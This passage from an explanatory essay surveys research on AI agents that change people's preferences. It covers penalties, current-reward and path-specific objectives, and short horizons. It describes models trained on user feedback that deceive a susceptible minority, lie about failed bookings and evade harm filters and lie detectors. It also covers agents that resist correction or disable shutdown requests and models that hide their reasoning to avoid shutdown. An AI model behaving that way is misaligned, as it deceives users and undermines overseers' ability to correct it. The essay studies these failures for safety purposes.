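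There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs and approved of replies that encouraged the behavior. In the second, they asked the model to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The model rarely behaved badly at the start, except in some of the conversations about harmful choices. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views.

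In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by reducing the share of such users to as little as 2%, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible 2% from their background information, even when they weren't described as gullible, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. As with the campaign aimed at 400 voters, the model targeted a small group, so a measure averaged over all users would barely reflect it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

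The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried several versions, including a judge with written principles and one that rated harm from 1 to 5. The version most like a penalty kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted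 to visit New York in such weather. The judge was worse at recognising this behaviour than at recognising lies.

Displacement doesn't explain all the failures. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge correctly identified much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

The researchers chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, and no real users took part. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small susceptible group, but not how large that group is among real people. The conversations were also only one or two replies long. The judges assessed what the model said and did not compare users with a baseline, whereas a preference-shift penalty measures what happens to the person.

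### Penalties tested since then

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, came closer by penalising the effect on the listener. In their main training task, one language model played a seller trying to get a buyer, also a language model, to view a house. The house had five known features. The penalty measured how far the conversation had moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth:

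belief misalignment = (distance from truth after − distance from truth before) / number of the seller's messages.

A seller who truthfully mentions a garage lowers the belief misalignment score, but a penalty on every change of belief would count the same remark as influence. When 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deception, their ratings correlated slightly more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with a measure of any change in belief (0.74).

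Reinforcement learning against this measure reduced misalignment to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the developer's own chat version of the same model. The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, with wide variation between conversations, though Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice. The penalty may not have caused the drop, because a model trained only for the task reward, with a different algorithm, also scored 0.40. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations kept the task reward at 0.52 and reduced misalignment to 0.25.

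For the bus line, such a penalty would let the agent tell voters about the hospital stop while discouraging false claims about fares. The penalty works only for facts someone has listed in advance, so it doesn't cover the claim that the town would be better with fewer cars.

A designer can also add penalties while training is under way, in line with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep updating the objective. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model as a counsellor and another as a story writer. A reward model, which predicts what human judges would prefer, scored each reply. Every five training steps, a separate language model examined 32 replies for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and it could add one new penalty to a list:

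training score = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply.

Without penalties, the counsellor ended up starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". After 200 steps, the penalised counsellor scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark and the unpenalised one 3.37. The penalised story writer scored 60.5 and the unpenalised one 54.8. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, but a different judge also preferred the penalised counsellor.

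Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself by retraining it on about 15,000 extra comparisons that showed the habits they had found. The next counsellor exploited it again, mostly in different ways. This supports updating penalties during training, but the method detects a habit only after it has appeared in several replies. That delay is acceptable in a simulation, but too late for voters who have already received the letters. Most of the habits were faults of style or counselling technique, which are easier to see in a reply than a gradual change in someone's preferences.

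Researchers often measure sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this rate depends both on how far the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Penalising the rate could therefore produce a model that also resists users who are right.

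Shapira and colleagues tested their account of why sycophancy grows, but not their penalty. Across several reward models and question sets, agreeing replies received higher rewards on average than correct ones for roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. Their penalty needs a detector of agreement. They warn that polite neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy, how widely the model explores, and how close training keeps it to the original model.

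### Useful penalties and strict ones

These results support using imperfect penalties, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof of safety. The penalised counsellor and story writer did better than the unpenalised ones, even though the list of penalties was never complete. Filtering often reduced harm in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Even when influence moves to another channel, it may do less damage there. For example, a traveller who skips a trip because the model talked them out of it loses less than one who arrives at the airport without a ticket, although the second traveller is more likely to find out what went wrong.

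Making the penalties stricter can cause other problems. In *RLNVR* (2025), a language model faced separate penalties for echoing text, repetition, lack of variety and other faults. Together they could outweigh the reward for a good answer, and the model learned that the safest policy was to copy simple text from its prompt. *RLNVR* cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommended keeping their sum below half of a typical reward. However, if an agent can get a full reward by manipulating people, a penalty limited to half of that reward would still leave it with a net gain.

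The same tension appears in the choice of objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in 2024 and found that each either led to some undesirable influence or was too averse to risk to be practical. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for letting systems adapt to people within fixed bounds, so that they could vary their style and level of detail but not the facts. Gârbacea acknowledges that a personalised system might gradually shift its users' preferences to suit its own ends, but regards this risk as manageable and the drawbacks of refusing to personalise as certain. Under a similar rule, the bus-line agent could tell a patient about the hospital stop and a parent about the school stop, but couldn't quote them different fares.

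A designer could combine the two approaches by setting hard limits on acts that people can define and check, such as making false statements or hiding who is paying for the campaign, and putting a moderate weight on the estimated shift. The agent could still campaign, but no number of extra votes would make a detected lie worthwhile. It could also use true statements to produce a one-point shift across the whole town, unless the designer also limited the total shift.

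## Fixing the objective to present preferences

A penalty or a ceiling depends on an estimate of how much the agent has changed people's preferences. Two other designs try to avoid needing that estimate by changing how the agent values its plans, so that it gains nothing from changing preferences. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses current-reward objectives, which judge every future outcome by the present preferences or reward function. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes path-specific objectives, which ignore any effect that reaches the reward through people's preferences.

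### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that can raise their reward by interfering with how it is calculated. An agent might rewrite the program that computes its reward, or influence the feedback that program learns from. An agent that changes a person to get better ratings poses a similar problem.

At step k, an ordinary agent plans to maximise

R(S_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; θ_m),

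where S_t is the state of the world at step t, θ_t is the reward function in force at that step, and m is the last step. If the agent can change a later θ, it can raise its total without improving the world. A current-reward objective replaces every later θ with the present one:

R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k).

The sum still runs to the last step, so the agent can plan as far ahead as before. It can accept a poor result this month for a better one in a year, but changing people's preferences won't raise the score of next year's result.

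Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to check which incentives remain. It has a node for each decision, each reward and each relevant feature of the world, and an arrow wherever one may directly affect another. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a feature if it can use that feature as a means to reward. This is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision through the feature to the reward. The concept is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive, which also covers influence that is a by-product.

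### Agents that foresee a new objective and agents that ignore it

If the reward function changes during a project, a current-reward agent will pursue one objective now and another later. Its response depends on whether it takes the change into account when planning. Everitt and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One parameter sets the points for each diamond there, and another sets the points for each rock. The user wants diamonds, but the parameters initially reward rocks. The user corrects them if the agent crosses the user's square, and the agent can also flip them by stepping on them.

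| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both parameters to reward it, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward, foresees the correction | Avoids the user and the parameters, and collects rocks |
| Current-reward, ignores future corrections | Doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction, and collects diamonds |

The agent that foresees the correction avoids it because, once corrected, it would stop collecting rocks, which is a loss under its present objective. If the reward function represents a person's preferences, such an agent has a reason to lock them in by stopping the person from changing their mind. *The Veto Variable* (2026) infers more generally that an agent may treat the people who set and enforce its goal as part of the environment to be shaped.

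The agent that ignores possible corrections when planning assumes it will pursue today's objective until the end, so it sees no advantage in avoiding the user. But it may waste work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area for several steps and then having to clear them out to make room for diamonds. In a year-long project, a client's change of mind could waste months in the same way.

A designer could also get the wrong kind of agent by accident. Everitt and colleagues report that some variants of SARSA, a standard training algorithm, may produce agents that foresee the change, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may produce agents that ignore it.

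The results depend on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.
- Each reward depends on the state of the world, and not on which reward function is in force when that state arrives.

The agent that ignores corrections needs only the first and third assumptions. Everitt and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong when these assumptions fail. If others can see the agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that foresees changes may also make one just to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

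They also describe agents that prepare for changes without resisting them. One treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. Another uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy. Neither agent gains by changing what the user wants. But both gain by learning it sooner, so an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The second agent may also disregard a real change of mind that would not have happened under the harmless policy.

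*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a way to make an agent accept corrections even when it knows they may come. In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target has to cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Suppose that reaching the target earns 10 points, the detour to the button loses 1, and the square triggers a request half the time. Going straight to the target earns 10 points if the agent refuses requests and an average of 5 if it obeys them, while pressing the button first earns 9. An ordinary agent therefore refuses requests, and if the designer forbids refusal, it presses the button.

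Hudson's method scores each route as if the agent refused all requests, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. The direct route is now worth 10 plus the bonus and the detour 9 plus the bonus, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson found that the method worked in grid worlds. A version that changed only the prompts greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a shutdown.

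An agent built this way has no reason to give up anything to talk its client out of new instructions. But Hudson's method keeps whatever else the original goal rewards. If that goal is to win a vote, the agent has as much reason as before to change voters' minds.

### When the reward function belongs to a person

A computer program's reward function can be kept private, but people act on their preferences, and their actions change the world. Even with the reward function fixed to present preferences, the agent's letters in the bus-line town can still affect the result of the vote by changing the voters' preferences.

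The effect of a current-reward objective therefore depends on whose preferences the designer fixes. If the designer fixes the charity's preferences, the agent has an incentive to persuade voters, because the charity wants the line and voters' opinions are just another factor in whether it gets built. If the designer fixes the voters' preferences, combined by majority, the agent judges the line by today's opinion. With support at 45%, it would count the line as a loss and work against the charity, its client.

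Fixing preferences makes more sense for a personal assistant, whose user is also the person it is most likely to influence. A designer can train a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and use it to score everything the assistant does. But freezing the model also preserves any mistakes in it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found an example in a current preference model that was the same size as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several replies to each of a set of artificial prompts, and the preference model picked the best. It sometimes picked a reply that could disempower the user over alternatives that would not. The preference was not strong. It may arise because people tend to like such replies in the short term. A frozen preference model with this flaw would keep rewarding such replies for as long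 as the assistant was in use.

An assistant with an accurate frozen model may still change its user, because the outcome that a person now ranks highest may be one that changes them, as the poet's case showed.

### Cutting the path through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues consider the case where preferences affect the rest of the world. They divide the world into a robust state S, which a designer can safely reward, and a delicate state Z, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be an example of a delicate state, since there may be no ethical way to rank them and a skilled manipulator could do harm by changing them. Leaving Z out of the reward function is not enough to protect it, because the agent can still alter Z as a way to change S.

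Farquhar and colleagues therefore edit the causal diagram. They delete the arrows that lead into Z from the agent's present and future actions, and from the robust state that those actions affect. They keep the arrows leading out of Z, because people's preferences still affect what happens. Training then scores an action in four steps:

1. Take the action, and assume a policy for the agent's later actions.
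2. Fill in people's preferences at each later step with values that don't depend on the action.
3. Simulate the rest of the world with people acting on those filled-in preferences.
4. Add up the reward.

The designer can fill in the preferences in three ways.

| Method | Filled-in preferences | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would develop under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
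| State baseline | Those predicted by a rule for how preferences usually develop | The designer knows the usual course |
| Fixed state | Those people have at the time of the decision | Preferences would change little anyway |

A frozen preference model is an example of the fixed-state method. If the designer instead uses the preferences that the agent's policy would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

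A penalty compares two forecasts of people's preferences, one with the agent's influence and one without it. A path-specific objective uses only the forecast without the agent's influence. That forecast was the learned model's least accurate in the 2022 recommender experiment, but errors in it do less damage here. However inaccurate it is, the agent gains nothing by changing people's real preferences, as long as the preferences the objective uses in their place don't depend on the agent's action.

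### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the task ends | 1 point, and the task ends |
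| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, 0 points | 0 points |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10 points. A path-specific agent with a fixed state evaluates every plan as if the person would stay on the path. Under that assumption barging doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1 point.

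The path-specific agent's lower reward is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If the reward function subtracted 11 points for barging, the standard agent would end up with −1 and the path-specific agent would still have 1. A designer could add that deduction in this example, but the path-specific method is meant for cases where nobody knows how large the deduction should be.

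The path-specific agent still responds to changes it had no reason to cause. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent plans from that new state and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took advantage of this, which raised its average reward to 1.43. After a deduction for barging, the average was 0.9.

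They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it is less attractive when the accident changes someone's opinions. Suppose the bus-line agent sends out a wrong fare by mistake, and this leads many residents to support the line. A fixed-state agent would take their new opinions as given at its next decision. Although it had no reason to mislead them, it would also have no reason to correct the error.

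### Preferences that drift without a push

Preferences can still change when an agent has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who received good recommendations came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

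The experiment trained a population of recommenders and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. The path-specific versions ranked recommenders by scores calculated from filled-in preferences. All three ways of filling in preferences slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as it did without path-specific scoring, and training took less than 15% longer.

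However, users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing a user the same topic. This happens whether or not the recommender gains from the drift.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that side effects nobody is aiming for be unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions.

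One harmful example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a system is stable. They describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A recommender that aims only to interest this user will radicalise them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues cite the recommender simulation as evidence that many real settings are unstable, so their definition of influence includes side effects.

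Stability is an even stronger assumption for an open-ended agent. Voters' beliefs may have withstood years of leaflets and speeches, but that is weak evidence that they would withstand an agent that can write to each voter every week. The agent may also have side effects from work unrelated to opinion. For example, if it fills the local paper with bus timetables, it may crowd out news about the school.

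### Why experiments cannot settle the score

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone, such as trials in real towns, can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. The problem arises when the agent's action changes something that affects the reward both through preferences and in another way. The free trial bus, for example, provides transport, which the objective should count, but also changes how residents feel about buses, which the objective should ignore.

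Suppose the agent can either ask the council for a trial bus or stay silent. Residents like buses only if a trial bus runs, and the reward is 1 if a bus runs and residents like buses. The path-specific score for asking combines the council's decision after a request with the preferences residents would have had if the agent had stayed silent. The score is therefore 1 only if the council would run a bus whether or not the agent asked.

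An experiment in many towns finds that half the councils run a bus after a request, and half run one without a request. At least three explanations fit this result:

- The request makes no difference. Half the councils would run a bus in both cases, so the average score is 0.5.
- The request persuades every unwilling council and puts off every willing one. No council would run a bus in both cases, so the average score is 0.
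- What a council does after a request is unrelated to what it would do without one. A quarter of the councils would run a bus in both cases, so the average score is 0.25.

Adding more towns doesn't help, because each council either receives a request or doesn't, and nobody sees what it would have done otherwise. The designer has to assume something about how a council's decision with a request relates to its decision without one, such as that the two are independent. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can make such assumptions in a simulation, and that milder assumptions can sometimes give upper and lower limits on the effect.

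If the assumption is wrong, the agent still has no incentive to change preferences, but it may misjudge its other plans. In this example, it might value a request at 0.5 when the correct value is 0, and spend months asking for buses that have no benefit under its own objective.

### Who draws the diagram

The method also requires a causal graph, and someone has to decide which parts of it are delicate. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis is descriptive and shows what an agent has an incentive to do once someone has supplied the graph. Farquhar and colleagues accept that drawing the graph is difficult in real settings, that psychological states are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

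For a recommender, the list of delicate variables may contain only the user's preferences, but the designer of the bus-line agent would have to consider the opinions of voters, councillors, journalists and the charity's own staff. If the designer forgets the councillors, the agent can still gain by manipulating them, just as it could gain by using a channel of influence that a penalty didn't cover.

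*CIVeX* (2026) shows how much information a careful check would require. It proposes that an AI agent should produce a certificate before taking any action that changes the state of a system. The certificate would contain a causal graph, an argument that the available data can identify the action's effect or at least set limits on it, a cautious estimate of the benefit, and a limit on the possible harm. This might be feasible for a change to a database, but for a letter to a newspaper the graph would have to include the editor, the readers and the people they talk to.

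The agent itself might supply some of this information. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that others can extract this model from its behaviour. They mention path-specific objectives among the safety proposals that need an accurate model. Suppose an agent succeeds at goals of up to n stages at least 1 − d times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of some change is P, the error in the extracted probability is at most

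√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

With n = 50 and d = 0.04, the limit is about 10 percentage points for a change that happens half the time. For a change with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 2 points, which is twice the probability. That matters for preferences because the chance that a voter changes her mind in any one week may be very small.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules stay the same, and that the agent observes it fully, whereas nobody can observe voters' preferences directly. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can achieve all these goals without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other. A designer needs to know this to decide which arrows to cut.

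Later work suggests further limits. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent's model is likely to be accurate only in some parts of a large environment. An agent could therefore plan a campaign well but have a poor model of how a trial bus changes what people want. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study whether people can extract a model's knowledge, and its title indicates a negative result.

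### Protected opinions and a task that depends on them

Suppose the designer overcomes these difficulties and protects the voters' opinions. With the fixed-state method, the agent evaluates every plan as if support for the line would stay at 45%. It therefore gives no weight to persuading people, which is what the charity hired it to do. An honest letter about the hospital stop has no more value in its planning than a blank sheet of paper, because neither changes the predicted vote.

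The agent might still win by offering supporters a lift to the polling station, or by getting the vote held on a day when opponents are away. Neither requires anyone to change their mind, so protecting opinions doesn't discourage either plan. If no such plan works, all plans score the same, and the objective gives the agent no reason to choose an honest campaign over a dishonest one or over doing nothing.

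If the designer leaves opinions unprotected, the agent can do its job, but it gains as much from a vote won by deception as from one won by honest argument. Filling in the opinions differently doesn't help. Suppose the designer fills in the opinions voters would hold after an honest campaign by people, which would produce 50% support. The agent then plans as if support were 50% whatever it does, so it still gains nothing by running an honest campaign itself.

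The conflict doesn't arise in every task. An agent that books travel or repairs software can do its work without changing anyone's values, and protecting those values would barely hinder it. The conflict is strongest in campaigning, teaching and therapy.

### Permitting named forms of persuasion

The best reply is to protect opinions from only some kinds of influence. The designer adds a variable to the diagram for the facts each voter knows. The objective counts effects that pass from a letter to those facts, then to the voter's opinion and the vote. It excludes effects that reach her opinion in any other way, such as through fear, flattery or false beliefs.

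Suppose an honest letter about the hospital stop would raise support from 45% to 48%, and the same letter with an invented deadline would raise it to 52%. The agent's planning would then use these figures:

| Effects that the objective counts | Support after the honest letter | Support after the letter with a false deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 48% | 52% |
| None that pass through opinions | 45% | 45% |
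| Only those that pass through accurate facts | 48% | 48% |

The third objective rewards the agent for informing voters but neither rewards nor penalizes it for inventing a deadline, so the designer would still need a rule against false statements.

Some evidence suggests that a persuasive goal need not lead to manipulation. *CogManip* (2026) instructed AI assistants to pursue aims such as steering a user towards a particular option. DeepSeek-V3.2 used emotional control strategies, while GPT-5.4's manipulation score hardly changed. However, the study did not train the models on the results. An agent trained to win votes would have a stronger push towards whatever works, so how its objective counts influence would matter more.

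To use such an objective, a designer needs to know how much accurate facts alone would change people's opinions. One way is to give some people a plain statement of the facts and others a conversation with the agent, then compare how their opinions change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* made a comparison of this kind, giving some participants a static card instead of a conversation. It also measured the model's manipulative behaviour separately from changes in people's beliefs. This is useful because honest messages can change beliefs too, and manipulative ones can fail to.

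Indirect channels are harder to handle. A newspaper story can inform its readers and alarm them at the same time, so it again affects the vote by both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Experiments can't separate the two effects without further assumptions.

The designer also has to decide which facts the agent may present. If any accurate fact is allowed, the agent can tell voters about the hospital stop and leave out the cost of the line. The designer could require a balanced set of facts, but the two sides of the campaign would probably disagree about which facts to include. If the designer protects opinions on questions of value, such as whether the town should have fewer cars, the agent has no reason to argue, even honestly. But if those opinions are left unprotected, the agent can gain from any argument that works.

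This reply also brings back some of the measurement that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid. The agent now earns reward for the predicted effect of facts on opinion, so it gains from errors in that prediction. If the model overestimates how strongly voters respond to statistics about road accidents, for example, training will favour letters full of those statistics.

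## Whether a short horizon removes the incentive to influence people

Shortening the agent's optimisation horizon requires neither the causal diagram nor the forecast of people's preferences that path-specific objectives need. An agent that ignores later rewards has no incentive to work now to make people easier to satisfy later.

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied short-sighted learners because they should have no incentive to change their users. But YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconciled these views in 2024 by separating three effects of a longer horizon: it makes more kinds of influence possible, allows time for the later gains from influence to outweigh any early losses, and reveals the long-term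 harm of influence.

### More kinds of influence, and more time to profit

Some ways of influencing people take many steps. If wearing down a person's objection takes twenty steps, a system trained over a ten-step horizon never finishes, so training can't reinforce the method. A longer horizon makes such slow methods possible, and all the quick ones remain available.

Influencing someone also loses the system points at first, which it has to make up later. In Bob's case, the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy content and earns 100 each time after that, while leaving him alone earns 10 points per step.

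| Horizon in steps | Leave Bob alone | Show content at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

More generally, suppose that the first step of influence costs c, each later step earns g, and leaving the person alone earns n per step, with g larger than n. Over H steps, influence earns g(H − 1) − c and leaving the person alone earns nH, so influence pays if

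H > (c + g) / (g − n).

For Bob, the right-hand side is 200/90, or about 2.2, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step onward. If he objected ten times as strongly, at −1,000 points, the net gain would begin at the thirteenth step, so a stronger objection delays the conversion but does not prevent it.

A short horizon doesn't undo earlier influence either. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, even a system with a horizon of one step will keep him one by showing him the content he now wants. If a company shortened the horizon after noticing a problem, people could still be left with the preferences the previous system gave them.

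### When influence is bound to pay

Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and chance plays no part in it.
- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the first.
- A particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves the person permanently into the second.
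- After the change, some policy earns a higher average reward per step in the long run than any policy that leaves the person unchanged.

The theorem applies to real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. As in Bob's case, the agent loses a fixed number of points by changing the person, but its advantage grows with every further step. An advantage of only 0.1 points per step makes up for a loss of 100 points after 1,000 steps.

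Bob doesn't meet the conditions, because he returns to his old views after one step without conspiracy content. The incentive to convert him exists anyway, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A designer also can't use the theorem to determine how long a horizon is long enough, and real people have more than two states and change partly by chance. The theorem is useful in practice for its last condition, which a designer can check by asking whether the system could make the user easier to please.

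### Clickbait

Some influence increases an agent's total reward only when the horizon is short. In the clickbait example from the 2024 paper, a misleading headline brings a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned and lowers later rewards.

Suppose a user gives news 5 points and clickbait 8, but after clickbait gives the next item only 1 point, whatever it is, before returning to the usual scores. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by anything earns 9 points and news twice earns 10, so a system with a two-step horizon starts with news.

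But news followed by clickbait would earn 13. In a run with a fixed end, clickbait remains the best choice on the last step, because the user's disillusionment comes after the run ends. A system that always looks two steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it always shows news. Agents often do have a last step, though. In the final week before the vote, the bus-line agent could promise a bus every five minutes, and voters would discover that the promise was false only after the agent had earned its reward.

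Derek, the would-be poet, is a similar case. With a horizon of one step, even real-time reward favours pushing him into poetry, because he comes to dislike a poet's life only after that step.

A longer horizon discourages harmful influence only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designer lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, since disillusioned users click less. But the change makes it worthwhile for the recommender to foster addiction, since addicted users click more.

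Testing a few horizons may not reveal the problem. In another of their examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the third, and the reward falls by 1 point each step after that. Influence earns more in total only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who checked horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence at either.

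The same trade-off applies to a recent argument for longer horizons in chatbots. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticise developers for relying on ratings of immediate satisfaction, which miss effects that build up over months. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. They want training to account for long-term well-being, which would expose such harms but would also give a system more time to benefit from influencing users. For example, if well-being were measured by users' own reports, a system could raise the scores by lowering what users expect of their lives.

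### How selection can restore foresight

Even if a designer chooses a short horizon, the finished system may not act short-sightedly. Krueger and colleagues trained learners myopically in an inner loop and used population-based training as the outer loop. This method trains many learners in parallel, compares them, and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

They used two small "unit tests", in which a learner can do worse now to make its future easier. In one of them, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

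| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperation in this test is a warning sign because it means the learner is giving up immediate reward for later reward.

Without the outer loop, learners trained by a standard myopic method almost always defected. With it, they often cooperated, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent. In the other test, learners predicted two random numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them was a poor guess, but it fixed the other number at zero on the next step. Selection again favoured learners that gave up some immediate accuracy to make later predictions easier.

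Part of the explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop. But some learners cooperated even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier and is now receiving the benefit, so selecting for high current reward favours cooperators.

This correlation can matter even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning learned to cooperate most of the time, although the researchers had set it to maximise only immediate reward. This happened only when they started it in the favourable state and gave it a made-up record of defecting leading to a bad result.

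Krueger and colleagues then built the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. They trained twenty recommenders to predict clicks, with and without selection every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of returning users changed faster. At equal accuracy, selection led to more change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, perhaps because less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity to influence users. Since the simulation has drift built in, the experiment shows how much selection can add to it, not whether real users would drift.

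### Moving learners between groups of users

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner benefits, because the first is no longer in that environment. The outer loop compares learners with one another, so helping another learner lowers a learner's own chance of being copied.

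With swapping, the unit test results were close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, however, swapping did not significantly change how fast or how far users drifted under selection.

The difference arises because the copies in the unit tests stay alike, so the same behaviour works in each. The recommender's copies start with identical users, but those users' tastes diverge as different recommenders influence them, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner eventually returns to copies it has visited before, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

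In a 2022 repeat of the recommender experiment, swapping reduced the drift in users' preferences at first but increased it by the end, so a short trial would have made swapping look successful. Swapping delayed the drift by slowing the recommenders' learning. But practice on varied groups of users eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

Swapping would be even harder to apply to the bus-line agent. A company could move its agents between towns every week, but if they all ran the same model, one agent's persuasion would benefit another copy of that model. The persuasion would still improve the model's results when the company compared it with a different model.

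### Outer loops around an agent

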